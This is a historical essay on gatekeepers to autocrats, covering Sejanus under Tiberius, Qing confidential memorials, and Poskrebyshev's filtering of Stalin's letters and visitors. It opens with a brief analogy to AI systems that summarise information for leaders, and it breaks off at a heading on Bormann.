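# Gatekeepers to dictators, from Bormann and Poskrebyshev to AI intermediaries

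## What a gatekeeper to a ruler does, and the case of Sejanus

A gatekeeper to a ruler is a person or system that visitors, papers or orders must pass through on their way to or from the ruler. Private secretaries, chiefs of staff, bodyguards and relatives have all held the position, often under a modest title. Some became more important than ministers. The best-known modern examples are Alexander Poskrebyshev, who ran Stalin's private office, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary. AI systems now do part of this work by sorting and summarising what some leaders read. All these cases raise the question of whether an intermediary can capture a ruler by controlling what he sees, without ever persuading him by argument.

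Tacitus, in *The Annals*, the history of the early Roman emperors that he wrote around AD 109, describes a courtier who hoped to do something close to this. In AD 25 Lucius Aelius Sejanus, commander of the emperor's Praetorian Guard, wrote to the emperor Tiberius asking to marry Livilla, the widow of Tiberius's son Drusus. Tiberius put him off. He added that the magistrates and nobles who called on Sejanus were openly saying he had climbed far above his rank. Sejanus forgot about the wedding and began to worry about his callers. If he shut his door on them he would lose influence, and if he let them in he would give his accusers more to talk about. So he set out to get Tiberius away from Rome. "Access to the emperor would be under his own control", as Tacitus puts it, and most letters would pass through his hands too, because soldiers carried them. He also expected that an ageing man, softened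 by seclusion, would hand over more of the work of government. Tiberius left in AD 26, settled on the island of Capri the next year, and never came back to the city. (The historian Yuval Noah Harari has used the story as a warning about AI.)

### Four powers, and persuasion

Tacitus mentions people and letters. A gatekeeper can have four distinct powers over a ruler's dealings with the world, but few gatekeepers hold all four.

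A gatekeeper's plainest job is to decide who gets into the room, or into what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called the antechamber of power. According to *Seianus Augustus*, Champlin's (2012) study of Sejanus's rise, ancient accounts describe consuls coming to his house at dawn as early as AD 23 with private requests for him to pass on to Tiberius. By 28, when the two men crossed from Capri to the mainland, senators waited day and night in the fields and on the shore, and fawned on Sejanus's own doorkeepers.

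Filtering papers means choosing what reaches the ruler, when and in what order, without stating anything false. A commander whose soldiers carry the post can lose a letter, hold it for a week, or deliver it after worse news has arrived that morning. Summarising goes further, because the gatekeeper replaces a document with a shorter account and the ruler sees the gatekeeper's reading instead of the evidence. When the consuls gave Sejanus their requests at dawn, he could likewise put their case in his own words.

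A gatekeeper who transmits a ruler's orders to the people who must act on them can choose the wording, delay the orders or invent them. Sejanus never had this power to himself. Tiberius kept writing to the Senate in his own name, and one of those letters led to Sejanus's execution.

Persuasion, by contrast, means changing the ruler's beliefs or wishes through argument, flattery or false statements addressed to him. A selective summary is still a summary, but if the gatekeeper puts a falsehood into it, he is lying to the ruler, and that counts as persuasion here. The distinction matters because a ruler has a chance to defend himself against a claim made to his face by questioning it, but he can't question a letter he doesn't know exists.

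Two stories about the death of Drusus in AD 23 show the difference. In the version Tacitus accepts, Sejanus had Drusus poisoned slowly, so that it looked like illness, and eight years passed before anyone found out. In a popular rumour, which Tacitus rejects, Sejanus whispered to Tiberius that Drusus meant to poison him and that he should refuse the first cup at his son's table. Tiberius then handed the cup to Drusus, who drank it and died. Tacitus argues that no man of ordinary prudence, let alone one as experienced as Tiberius, would kill his only son on a whisper without hearing him; he would have tortured the servant who brought the poison and looked for whoever was behind it. Such a surprising accusation would have put Tiberius on his guard, but because Sejanus said nothing, Tiberius had nothing to check. Sejanus did not need to control access to Tiberius to keep this secret. For the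 first three years Tiberius still lived in Rome, among hundreds of people who could have told him if they had known.

### When is a ruler captured?

From here on, a ruler counts as captured when he regularly makes decisions that serve an intermediary's aims and that he would not make if he were fully informed. A single such decision is not enough, since almost any official can hide one awkward letter.

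Influential gatekeepers often fail this test, because two more ordinary explanations fit much of the same evidence. The gatekeeper may be doing what the ruler wants, turning away people the ruler would have turned away himself and finding pretexts for things the ruler already wished to do. Such a ruler would make the same decisions if he were told everything. Or the gatekeeper may merely save the ruler effort, since nobody can read every petition from an empire. A ruler who delegates the reading will make some mistakes that a better-informed man would avoid, but those mistakes should not consistently benefit the gatekeeper.

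The test is hard to apply, because nobody can rerun a reign with honest reports reaching the ruler. The best substitute is to look at cases where the missing information arrived late, or where the gatekeeper disappeared, and see whether the ruler changed course. Roman historians reasoned about Tiberius this way.

Gatekeeping matters most in a personalist dictatorship, a regime in which one person decides without effective checks from party, army or courts. To control what an assembly knows, someone must mislead several hundred people who talk to one another, and a petitioner whom one senator refuses can try another. When one man decides, controlling access to him is enough. Tacitus saw that one-man rule changed what a historian had to study. When the people or the nobility ruled, he wrote, the wise studied the temper of the crowd or of the Senate; now that Rome was ruled by a single despot,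 there was something to learn from apparently trifling events around him.

Tiberius's Rome fits the definition imperfectly. Tacitus says that until Drusus died the Senate still handled public business and its leading men could speak freely, and Champlin places the period between a dying republic and a monarchy that had hardly begun. But Sejanus's power was highly personal. He was not a senator until the last year of his life. Champlin describes him as the private agent of an absent employer, though one who commanded some 10,000 guardsmen, the only significant military force in Italy.

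### How far Sejanus controlled what Tiberius knew

Sejanus had been earning Tiberius's trust for more than a decade before he controlled access to him. Tacitus says that Tiberius, guarded with everyone else, spoke freely to Sejanus and praised him before the Senate as the partner of his toils. In AD 26, as the court travelled south, it was dining in a cave by the sea at Spelunca when rocks fell from the roof and crushed several guests and servants. Soldiers rushed in and found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding the emperor with his body. Champlin writes that Tiberius trusted him absolutely from then on. Without such trust, an intermediary could hardly have persuaded a suspicious man to live on an island and let soldiers under someone else's command carry his letters.

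Sejanus had to persuade Tiberius to leave Rome. Tacitus has him complaining about the crowds and drudgery of the capital and praising the quiet of the country, at a time when Tiberius could still hear from anybody he liked. Sejanus's arguments may not even have been what decided him. During the treason trial of Votienus Montanus, a popular wit, a military witness insisted on repeating, over shouts of protest, every insult the accused had uttered about the emperor. Tiberius was badly shaken to learn in open session what people said of him in private. He decided to keep away from the Senate, and so cut himself off from speakers who confronted him with remarks that were, Tacitus says, often true.

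Tacitus follows most historians in blaming Tiberius's withdrawal to Capri on Sejanus, but he came to doubt this explanation because Tiberius stayed in the same solitude for six years after Sejanus died. He says he often wonders whether the emperor simply wanted to hide his cruelty and vices, and he reports that others blamed a domineering mother or embarrassment about a stooping body and blotched face. His doubt is reasonable, because if Sejanus alone had kept Tiberius on Capri, one would expect the emperor to leave once Sejanus was gone. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an old man who has just discovered a traitor in his household may have new reasons to stay behind sentries. But it makes it more likely that Sejanus recommended a retirement Tiberius already wanted than that he imposed it on him.

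Capri suited a gatekeeper because it had few landing places and nobody could come ashore without the sentries knowing. It also suited Tiberius, who had issued an edict telling the public not to disturb him and had posted soldiers to keep the townspeople away. Tacitus says that Sejanus worked harder than ever there to exploit the emperor's readiness to suspect people. His targets were Agrippina, the widow of Tiberius's popular nephew and adopted son Germanicus, and her eldest son Nero (not the later emperor). Soldiers recorded every message and visit the two received. Agents urged them to flee to the armies in Germany. They refused, and their enemies then accused them of having considered it.

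Sejanus was both persuading Tiberius and controlling access to him, and the two are hard to separate. He still had to make his accusations, but Tiberius, now away from Rome, no longer saw Agrippina or Nero at dinner or heard the gossip that might have cast doubt on the charges. In Rome Tiberius had once tested Agrippina by handing her some fruit, but the test misled him. She gave the fruit to the slaves untasted because Sejanus's agents had told her that Tiberius meant to poison her. Isolation made Sejanus's lies more effective, but they had already worked for years without it.

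Sejanus did not seal off the island either. A former consul, Cocceius Nerva, and a senior knight, Curtius Atticus, lived there with the emperor, along with some learned Greeks. Letters from others also reached Tiberius. Four ex-praetors wanted to be consul, an office that Tacitus says one could reach only through Sejanus. They trapped a friend of Germanicus's family into treasonable talk while three of them hid above the ceiling, then wrote to Tiberius about it themselves. Sejanus had no reason to stop that letter, since they were courting him. The modern historian Shotter notes that many of the policies Tiberius is praised for date from the years on Capri, and concludes that Tiberius did not lose control of affairs.

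Tiberius's decisions plainly served Sejanus in the ruin of Germanicus's family, but the case that he would have decided differently had he known more is weaker. Suetonius, in *The Life of Tiberius*, reports that Tiberius became crueller than ever after Sejanus died, and infers that Sejanus had given him the opportunities he wanted rather than egging him on. Elsewhere Suetonius claims that Tiberius promoted Sejanus so that his schemes would destroy Germanicus's children and leave the succession to Tiberius's own grandson. Tiberius himself wrote in a short autobiography that he had punished Sejanus for venting his hatred on those children. Suetonius scorns this claim, pointing out that Tiberius killed one of them when he already suspected Sejanus and another after Sejanus had fallen.

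In the autobiography, Tiberius pleads that he was captured by Sejanus. Rulers have good reason to make this claim, because it lets them present their crimes as the result of being deceived. Suetonius's inference also has a weakness. In his next chapter, he writes that Tiberius grew more savage because he had finally learned how Drusus died. If so, the executions after AD 31 were partly a response to new information, and they are weaker evidence of what Tiberius would have done without Sejanus in the years before.

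Sejanus may also have just spared Tiberius trouble, though that doesn't explain why so many consulships went to his own clients. A ruler who put off business would want a gatekeeper, and Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, calls Tiberius the greatest delayer of business of any king or tyrant. Tiberius was slow to receive ambassadors, and told his friends that if he dealt with them quickly, others would only come in their place.

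The best evidence of capture concerns what Tiberius knew about Sejanus himself. Cassius Dio, in book 58 of the *Roman History*, says that Sejanus had won over the emperor's companions so completely that they told him everything Tiberius said or did, while no one told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing. One would expect roughly this imbalance from a successful gatekeeper. Tiberius is known to have reversed himself only about Sejanus, once he found out what Sejanus was doing.

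### The fall of Sejanus, AD 31

Dio does not explain in that book how Tiberius learned that senators had begun to treat his minister as the real emperor, but he is clearer about what followed. Tiberius first cut off Sejanus's direct access to him. Pretending to be ill, he sent Sejanus ahead to Rome with tears, kisses and a promise to follow. He also made him consul, which Suetonius also reads as a device for getting him off the island. Sejanus now depended on letters like everybody else. Tiberius wrote constantly and contradicted himself, saying at one time that he was dying and at another that he was well and would arrive any day. He praised Sejanus, then denounced him. When Sejanus asked to come to Campania because his fiancée was ill, Tiberius told him to stay where he was. According to Dio, the uncertainty kept Sejanus from rebelling because he was never frightened enough for long enough.

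On the night before 18 October, an officer named Macro entered Rome with a sealed letter. Tiberius had secretly made him commander of the guard. Macro told one consul and the head of the night-watch what was planned. He told Sejanus, in confidence, that the letter would grant Sejanus the tribunician power, which would have made him co-ruler in law. Sejanus hurried happily into the Senate. Macro sent the guardsmen who were stationed outside back to their camp, replaced them with the night-watch, delivered the letter and left before anyone read it aloud.

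Tiberius's letter to the Senate was long and rambling. It included some other business, then a slight criticism of Sejanus, then something unrelated, then another complaint, and only at the end the order to keep him under guard. Dio thinks Sejanus would have rushed out and perhaps raised the troops if he had heard a general denunciation at the start, but each charge looked minor by itself, so he sat and waited for the next. By the end, officials were standing all round him. The Senate had him executed the same day. Tiberius had chosen what Sejanus learned and in what order, as gatekeepers do to rulers, and he could do it because he still had a messenger of his own. On Capri he kept ships ready in case the plan failed, and watched from a cliff for signals.

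Josephus supplies the missing account of how Tiberius learned that Sejanus was plotting against him. Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, discovered the plot, wrote down exactly what she knew, and gave the letter to Pallas, her most faithful servant, who took it to Capri. Josephus says Tiberius read it and killed Sejanus and his confederates. If this happened, Antonia used a parallel channel, a route to the ruler that does not pass through the gatekeeper. She sent the letter with her own servant instead of by the military post, and her standing with Tiberius came from her family and reputation, which Sejanus could not take away.

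Antonia's warning to Tiberius may well not have happened. Nicols (1975), in *Antonia and Sejanus*, argues that later generations invented her role. Josephus is the only ancient writer who makes her the decisive informant, and the only one who says the plot was aimed at Tiberius himself. Suetonius and Tacitus say the danger was to Germanicus's children, including the future emperor Caligula. Nicols traces the story to the family of the Jewish king Agrippa I, an admirer of Antonia's who was in Palestine when Sejanus fell. He also finds Pallas's prominence in the story suspicious. Pallas was an obscure slave in 31, but he became one of the most powerful men in Rome under the emperor Claudius, Antonia's son, and a story that flattered him and Antonia would have been welcome at that court. Dio mentions a secret letter from Antonia about Sejanus, but not in the book that covers Sejanus's fall.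 It appears in a later anecdote about the remarkable memory of her secretary Caenis, who became the mistress of the emperor Vespasian.

Nicols shows that people had good reasons to embellish the story, but this doesn't prove that no letter was sent. Still, the story is too doubtful to rely on heavily. Private letters certainly reached Capri a few years later. According to Josephus, Agrippa wrote to Tiberius from the port of Puteoli and got a friendly reply inviting him to the island. The day after Tiberius welcomed him there, a letter came from an official in Judea, reporting that Agrippa had run away from a large debt to the imperial treasury. Sejanus was dead by then, so these letters don't show what he would have let through.

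The rest of the evidence has similar problems. Tacitus's account of the fall is lost, along with most of the fifth book of *The Annals*. Dio wrote some two centuries after the event. Champlin thinks Dio's scene in the Senate must go back to an eyewitness, but he finds the surviving narratives as a whole thoroughly distorted by how the story ended, and sees no good evidence that Sejanus conspired against Tiberius. The testimony that Sejanus had poisoned Drusus came from his divorced wife and from two people under torture. The passage about controlling access and letters, which is the reason for starting with Sejanus, describes a private calculation that Tacitus could hardly have known and probably inferred from the result. It is safer to read it as a very intelligent Roman's analysis of what a gatekeeper would gain from an isolated emperor than as a record of what Sejanus thought. Tacitus's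 doubts about the withdrawal deserve more trust, because they weaken the case against a man he had spent a whole book portraying as a villain.

### A channel built to avoid intermediaries

Antonia, if she wrote at all, had to find her own way to reach the emperor privately. The Qing emperors of China gave their officials a regular way to do so. From the middle of the reign of the Kangxi Emperor (1662–1722), officials could send the throne confidential reports called palace memorials. The writer sealed his report in a packet and locked it in a case, and the inner court supplied both case and key, according to Google Arts & Culture. Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial* says that trusted household servants then carried it to the capital, where it reached the emperor without going through the Commission of Transmission, the office that handled routine submissions. The emperor read the original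 rather than a digest and wrote his answer on it in vermilion ink. It then went back to the sender, so no one else could reword the reply. The National Palace Museum adds that emperors used these reports to learn about their own ministers, the subject on which Tiberius had been worst informed. The system took up much of the emperor's time. Ming-Qing Documents' *II.8 Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17*, a teaching guide to one such report, notes that officials came to use the channel for relatively minor questions as well, and over the eighteenth century the emperors relied increasingly on a Grand Council of inner-court ministers to handle the work. The report in the guide dates from 1860, when British and French troops held Beijing and the Xianfeng Emperor had fled to his summer capital. His brother, left behind to negotiate, copied out in full an edict that the British had drafted in the emperor's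 name and sent it to him by the fastest military post. The emperor wrote back to ask whether the British wanted it only for the exchange of treaties or meant to send it to every province.

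## Poskrebyshev and the papers that reached Stalin, 1924–1953

Whereas the Qing emperors gave their officials a way round intermediaries, Stalin had most of the papers meant for him sent through a single office, which Alexander Poskrebyshev ran for more than twenty years. Poskrebyshev, a shoemaker's son from Vyatka province, had trained as a medical orderly. He began working for Stalin in 1924 and lost his post only a few months before Stalin died in March 1953.

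Poskrebyshev had some share of all four of a gatekeeper's powers. He sat outside Stalin's door, chose papers for him, condensed them and sent out Stalin's decisions. The archives still hold some of the lists that his office drew up for Stalin, so historians can study Poskrebyshev in a way that they cannot study Sejanus.

### From the Secret Department to the Special Sector

The office began as the Secret Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Danish historian Niels Erik Rosenfeldt published his first work on it in 1978 and a two-volume study in 2009. Zakharova (2009) summarizes his account in a review with the same title as the study, *The “Special” World*. The department's staff grew from twelve in the early 1920s to about a hundred by the end of the decade. The Bolsheviks had learned secrecy as an underground party, and by then they treated every party and government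 resolution as secret unless it carried a note to the contrary, and even agriculture had become a confidential subject.

In 1934 the party officially created the Special Sector, headed by Poskrebyshev. Rosenfeldt thinks it had already existed for some years and was more than the old Secret Department under a new name. In his view, it gave the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party, its own confidential secretariat, separate from the Central Committee's. In practice, both the Secret Department and the Special Sector worked as Stalin's private chancellery, the latter until the General Department replaced it in 1952. Regional party organisations also set up special sectors, whose heads became personal assistants to the local party bosses.

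The Special Sector sent out and stored the country's most sensitive papers, including compromising material on officials and war mobilisation plans. From the 1920s, officials who received extracts from the Politburo's minutes had to return them within eight days and destroy any copies. During the Great Terror of 1937–38, the secret police swamped Stalin's secretariat with lists of arrested people awaiting sentence.

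Government decisions went the same way. In Rosenfeldt's reconstruction, a minister or Politburo member would talk to Stalin and then send him a draft, which Stalin discussed with his assistant and corrected. Sometimes the draft then went to the Politburo or the Council of Ministers for approval, which was a formality. At other times the people concerned got a telephone call, or the paper back with Stalin's notes. Poskrebyshev was therefore well placed to reword or delay an order, though Zakharova gives no example of him doing so.

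The Special Sector also controlled what Stalin's colleagues knew, perhaps more tightly than what Stalin himself knew, and he used it to keep information from them. Rosenfeldt argues that they gave way to him out of fear but also because he was better informed than they were on every question.

Rosenfeldt describes Poskrebyshev as a man of almost superhuman capacity who went through hundreds of documents a day and presented them to Stalin in condensed form. Three hundred documents in a twelve-hour day would have left him less than two and a half minutes for each. He must have relied heavily on the people who had read them before him, most of all for the letters that ordinary people wrote to Stalin.

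### How a letter travelled

In 1952 A. E. Bagno, a student at a village school, wrote to Stalin about two women from a collective farm who were on trial for stealing bread. Under 1947 decrees, such thefts could bring ten years in prison. Bagno asked whether abundance had forced the women to steal, and told Stalin, "Create bearable material conditions first and then judge."

In *Letters to Stalin*, the historian Khlevniuk reconstructs the route such a letter took. Clerks registered it and passed it to a "reader", who went through the mail and sorted it. Many letters went straight to the archive unanswered. Readers sent others to a ministry or a local authority, and set some aside for Stalin's senior colleagues or for Stalin. Other staff later checked whether and how the recipient had dealt with the letter. In May 1939 Poskrebyshev proposed a letters department of twenty-nine people, including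 fifteen readers. By March 1950 the department had twenty people, who also looked after Stalin's library.

The most interesting letters went up to the heads of the Special Sector, and after the war Poskrebyshev made the final selection himself. The resulting summary, entitled "Letters and requests addressed to Comrade Stalin", gave each writer's name, social status and place of work, a short account of the letter, and the person or office it had gone to. Poskrebyshev attached the full text of any letter he wanted Stalin to read in full, and for the rest Stalin received only the summary entry.

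Bagno's letter got as far as Poskrebyshev and is still in his files. He included it as a note in the summary for August–September 1952 and sent the letter itself to Georgy Malenkov, who oversaw agriculture. The same summary came with three letters for Stalin to read in full. One set out a plan for turning the building of Moscow into a "great construction project of communism". Another asked him to clarify the legacy of the utopian socialists, and the third, from a party member, asked why the coming party congress would not discuss a new programme.

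### How much of the mail reached him

The summaries survive for the end of 1930, for January to July 1931 and, with gaps, for 1945 to 1952. In 1931 the staff still listed every letter, including those they meant to ignore, which they marked "gripes", "empty" or "letter of a deranged person". Khlevniuk puts the total for January to July at about 13,000, which suggests a little over 20,000 for the year. This was far fewer than the average of 77,000 a year that Mikhail Kalinin, the head of state, whom people regarded as their advocate, received between 1923 and 1935. From 18 January to the end of July, 314 letters reached Stalin's desk, about fifty a month, or roughly one in forty of those received.

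Nobody has found a count for later years, so Khlevniuk makes an estimate from the staffing plan of 1939. He assumes that a reader spent ten minutes on each letter, worked seven hours a day and took a month's holiday, and calculates that fifteen readers could get through 200,000 letters a year. That is slightly too high on his assumptions. At 630 letters a day, the readers would need about 317 working days, but an eleven-month year with one free day a week has fewer than 290, which lowers the total to about 180,000. Khlevniuk nevertheless thinks the real figure was probably above 200,000, because many letters were short and the readers probably worked more than seven hours a day. He also thinks the number of letters grew after the war.

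As the mail grew, Stalin saw less of it. The number of letters that Poskrebyshev marked for him to read in full fell to about ten a month in 1945–46, six in 1947, four in 1948–50 and two in 1951–52. If at least 200,000 letters arrived in 1952, then at two a month Stalin received about one in 8,000. The 200,000 is the less certain part of this estimate. The monthly figure is firmer, because the surviving summaries for ten months of 1952 contain twenty-one letters for Stalin. If only 100,000 letters arrived that year, the share would still be about one in 4,000.

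Stalin also had the notes. The summaries for 1952 listed about 220 letters in all, so on the same assumption he learned something about one in every 900 letters.

A tiny share is no proof of bad filtering, as no ruler could read 200,000 letters. The dispute is about which ones he got.

### What Poskrebyshev and his readers picked out

In 1931 the surest way to get a letter to Stalin was to claim to have met him. Mentioning shared work in the revolutionary underground was enough, and his staff apparently left it to Stalin to check whether the claim was true. They also passed on questions about Marxist theory, requests to name a collective farm after him, and every proposal for an invention. These included an anonymous offer of "death rays" from Egypt, which the staff noted was not particularly trustworthy.

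The staff were choosier with complaints. Peasants wrote in huge numbers because the state was forcing them into collective farms, but few of their letters went to Stalin. Khlevniuk finds that the staff preferred writers whom the party counted as socially friendly. One letter that reached Stalin came from a member of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, who reported frankly that officials were still arresting "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants, to meet a quota in a village that had none left. Khlevniuk believes the same letter from one of the victims would never have reached him. Letters from the regime's declared enemies occasionally got through, usually when they described abuses inside the police system. One came from a Trotskyist prisoner who described the brutality of the guards at a transit prison.

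In *On the Motives for Selecting the Correspondence for Stalin*, Volobuyev (2013) examined all 46 letters that Stalin received in full between January and July 1947. Twelve were greetings or thanks. Four people asked to see him, including the mother of a famous partisan, and three wanted money or a pension, including a teacher who had helped him escape from exile in 1909. One person asked Stalin when he had begun using that name. Volobuyev judged that just over half of the letters raised no public question. The rest included a pilot's detailed plan for killing wolves from aeroplanes and a proposal for a Soviet decoration for the late President Roosevelt.

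But the sample also contains letters that a timid secretary would have kept back. A Moscow worker and war veteran wrote that ordinary people in the capital were eating badly. A senior lieutenant in the Ministry of State Security complained that its headquarters made its officers work fourteen to sixteen hours a day and was full of bureaucracy and ignorance. A deported man argued for reviewing the cases of deportees like himself so that they could go free.

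Unlike Khlevniuk, Volobuyev doubts that a letter writer's social class influenced the selection and thinks that fame, or a link to somebody famous, counted for more. His own figures cast some doubt on this. The 46 letters include many from scholars, officers and writers. The only peasants who wrote were a group of Ukrainians resettled from Czechoslovakia, who thanked Stalin while people were dying of famine in the Soviet countryside. Stalin would hardly have learned of the famine from these letters, though he knew of it from party and police reports.

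One of the 46 gives a rare chance to compare a note with the letter it describes. P. V. Levchenko, a party member in Leningrad, proposed a monument to Roosevelt, and the official who wrote the note singled out that proposal. Most of the letter, however, praised the country's successes under Stalin and then asked who might succeed him at the head of the party, the state and the army. The official may have picked the monument because it was the only thing in the letter that called for a decision, or he may have preferred not to put the question of Stalin's death in writing. The omission did no harm here because Stalin had the full text. In the same seven months he received 267 other letters only as notes, and he could not have spotted a similar omission in any of them without sending for the original.

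Stalin could send for a paper, though. Someone, presumably Stalin, wrote "give to me" in the margin next to the entry for a retired officer's currency reform plan.

### Rosenfeldt's claim and Khlevniuk's answer

Rosenfeldt calls Poskrebyshev a gatekeeper, a term from communication theory, and judges that he had much more influence than the Politburo members closest to Stalin. Everything passed through his hands, he saw Stalin constantly, and Stalin discussed drafts with him. People at the time also thought he was worth approaching. In April 1947 Abram Einhorn, a former intelligence officer who had served eight years on a charge of spying, sent Poskrebyshev an appeal to have his case reopened, and Poskrebyshev included it in the summary for Stalin.

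Khlevniuk thinks the Special Sector had no agenda. He accepts that institutions across the Soviet system distorted what they reported, since a factory or ministry did better if it understated what it could produce and overstated what it needed. But the Special Sector had no production plan to fulfil, and nobody held it responsible for what the letters contained, so it gained nothing by hiding them and would have run a great risk. He concludes that the selection largely reflected Stalin's interests.

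Both historians could be right. Poskrebyshev may have mattered more than Molotov, the head of government for most of the 1930s, to an official who needed a hearing, and may still have been unable to make Stalin do anything he did not want to do. Rosenfeldt, in Zakharova's summary, portrays an all-powerful Stalin who controls all communication, and a ruler like that has not been captured by his gatekeeper. If Rosenfeldt means that Poskrebyshev also had more influence than the Politburo over policy, he needs cases in which a decision went Poskrebyshev's way. In *Stalins særligt hemmelige verden*, his remarks as an official opponent at Rosenfeldt's doctoral defense in 2009, Villaume asked whether the sources contain a single clear example of the secret apparatus playing an important or decisive part in policy. He noted that the thesis has very few examples of the apparatus affecting policy at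 all.

The best testimony to a secretary's influence on Stalin concerns Boris Bazhanov, not Poskrebyshev. Bazhanov worked for Stalin in the 1920s and defected in 1928. In an interview half a century later, he said that he often had to press Stalin for a quick answer, and that Stalin would ask him what ought to be done and then invariably do it. Bazhanov had some reason to exaggerate his own importance, and he was describing a period before Stalin was a dictator. His account also describes influence through advice rather than through control of the papers Stalin saw.

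The selection criteria fit Khlevniuk's account better than any theory of a scheming secretary. Poskrebyshev had nothing obvious to gain by filling Stalin's folder with questions about the base and the superstructure, or with a letter from Estonian schoolchildren who wanted to name their troop after Stalin. But Stalin cared about such things. In his last years he published articles on linguistics and economics as replies to letters, and people who wrote to him in 1952 asked about these works.

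Khlevniuk goes too far when he finds it hard to imagine why the staff would have concealed anything, because they had their own safety to think of. A clerk who sends up a letter about "death rays" from Egypt because he is afraid to throw it away is protecting himself, and perhaps so is one who leaves out a letter about a starving village. If so, the selection would lean towards what was safe to show, even if nobody wanted to steer policy. The lieutenant's complaint about the security ministry could have been passed on by a loyal secretary or by one with a grudge against the minister, and the summary would look the same.

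Khlevniuk's evidence also has a gap in the post-war years, when Poskrebyshev's selection was most severe. The letters department's archive for those years is lost, and with it most of the letters that the readers put aside. Khlevniuk therefore cannot compare what Stalin received with everything that arrived, as he does for 1931, when the comparison shows that the staff passed over letters from peasants. As a result, his claim that the office had no agenda rests mainly on his reading of the staff's motives.

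### When bad news got through

A better test is what Stalin did when unwelcome information reached him anyway, as it did in the autumn of 1952. V. F. Deikina, a party secretary at a railway station in Ryazan province, wrote that the shops did not have even rye bread. Poskrebyshev marked two letters for Stalin in the October–November summary, a lecturer's query about a passage in Stalin's latest book and a request on behalf of former prisoners of the Tsar. Deikina's letter appeared only as a note, but Stalin noticed it and had a hand in sending it to Malenkov. A. B. Aristov, one of the party's secretaries, went to Ryazan to investigate. On 17 November Stalin asked the secretaries for a report, and those present remembered that the talk moved on to food shortages in the whole country.

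The same summary included a letter from N. I. Kholodov, a vet from Moscow province. He reported that collective farming had collapsed in his district and that only material incentives for the farmers would help. The party's highest body discussed his letter on 3 December. Nikita Khrushchev, sent to check it, conceded several of its points but objected that Kholodov knew only the bad farms. Khrushchev then chaired a commission on livestock, which proposed better incentives and higher prices for what the state bought from the farms.

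Nothing came of this while Stalin lived, mainly because he objected on principle to easing the peasants' taxes. His successors took up the problem almost as soon as he died.

So the notes worked, at least sometimes. The letter that stirred Stalin most that autumn was one that Poskrebyshev had not thought worth his full attention. Once Stalin had the facts, he asked questions and sent people to look, but he kept his policy. This suggests that on the peasants, the subject on which his mail misled him most, his convictions mattered more than any gap in his information, though one episode cannot settle what he would have done with honest reports over twenty years. Khlevniuk calls him a partially informed leader who gave too much attention to theory and to greetings from loyal supporters.

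### Stalin's other sources

Stalin hardly ever visited a farm or a factory. He relied on letters and on reports from the party and the secret police to learn about the country. From the mid-1930s he also liked to check his diplomats' accounts against those of his own informants abroad, such as Ilya Ehrenburg, a writer working as a newspaper correspondent. An ordinary gatekeeper would find so many sources hard to control.

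Some of them did go through Poskrebyshev. A catalogue of 1934 documents from the Russian Presidential Library includes an intelligence report on Polish foreign policy with handwritten marks by the head of the secret police and the head of the Special Sector. In October of that year, after the king of Yugoslavia was murdered in Marseille, Poskrebyshev's deputy telegraphed the text of French and German newspaper articles to a colleague for Stalin. The Presidential Library also lists a secret police summary on Germany from February 1934, marked by both Stalin and a deputy chief of the police. A report that passed through the Special Sector did not strictly bypass Poskrebyshev, but the people who wrote it met Stalin and could ask what he had made of it. To hide a famine or a plot, Poskrebyshev would have had to remove it from several sets of papers, and someone could still have mentioned it to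 Stalin in person.

Much of the distortion in the information that reached Stalin began below Poskrebyshev. Rosenfeldt argues that fear led subordinates to keep unpleasant facts from Stalin and tell him what they thought he wanted to hear, especially in the months before the German invasion of June 1941. Even an honest secretary could not have prevented this. Villaume adds that the argument needs some qualification, because newly opened archives show that very critical reports on the country's defences reached Stalin in 1937 and 1938, at the height of the Terror.

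### What the visitor log can show

The secretaries outside Stalin's Kremlin office recorded who went in and when they came out. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, used these registers to measure how much company Stalin kept. They list about 2,800 visitors between 1930 and 1953, in some 30,000 entries. Stalin received visitors on almost half of his working days in Moscow and typically saw between forty and seventy different people in a month. Molotov was present for about 77 per cent of the recorded hours. Wheatcroft argues from these figures that Stalin worked with a team for most of his rule and wanted to hear its opinions. He adds that after 1953 Khrushchev, Molotov and the others had good reason to describe a lone dictator who had told them nothing, because that account also excused them.

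This is strong evidence that Stalin's secretary did not seal him off, at least until the late 1940s. Stalin received visitors on 250 days in 1939 and 136 in 1947, but on only 37 in 1952. His logged meetings fell from 1,009 hours in 1942 to 94 in 1951. Malenkov was present for 97 per cent of those 94 hours, so a visitor with a complaint about him would almost always have had to make it in front of him.

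Stalin's visitors and letters dwindled together, more likely because of his age than because Poskrebyshev was keeping them from him. Stalin was over seventy and spent 154 days of 1951 on holiday, and the flow of official documents to him had grown. Like Tiberius on Capri, he seems to have withdrawn largely because he wanted to. If Poskrebyshev had wanted Stalin to himself, he would presumably have shut out his rivals for influence first, yet Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief, were the two men who attended most of the remaining meetings.

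The log covers only one office, so it leaves out telephone calls, dinners at Stalin's country house and visits during his holidays in the south, where Beria and Andrei Zhdanov, another Politburo member, are known to have seen him. It records names and times but not what anyone said. It also omits people who asked for an appointment and did not get one, who would be the most important people to count when judging a gatekeeper. Poskrebyshev is not among the fifteen most frequent visitors, presumably because nobody logged a secretary who went in and out with the papers. Historians can therefore use the log to show how many other people had direct access to Stalin, but not to compare Poskrebyshev's influence with Molotov's.

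### Poskrebyshev's wife and his dismissal

In 1939 the secret police arrested Poskrebyshev's wife, Bronislava Metallikova, a doctor. He reportedly begged Stalin to release her, without success. The secret police shot her in October 1941. Poskrebyshev kept his job throughout and went on bringing Stalin his papers for eleven years after her death.

If Poskrebyshev had controlled Stalin, he would surely have saved his wife. We can learn less from her death about how he ranked against the Politburo, since the police also arrested the wives of Kalinin and Molotov, and neither husband could prevent it. Her death does weaken Khlevniuk's argument in one respect, because it gave Poskrebyshev as good a private reason to harm Stalin as anyone in the Kremlin had. The surviving summaries contain no sign that he ever acted on it.

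Stalin dismissed Poskrebyshev in the winter of 1952–53, reportedly after accusing him of letting secret papers leak. Historians can hardly tell whether Stalin decided differently without him, because Stalin was ill and had only weeks or months to live, and the log for 1953 lists visitors on only nine days. Stalin could dismiss him easily, without the precautions that Tiberius took against Sejanus, because Poskrebyshev commanded no troops and, unlike Martin Bormann, did not run a party machine of his own. He lived on as a pensioner until 1965.

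## Bormann, Lammers and access to Hitler, 1933–1945

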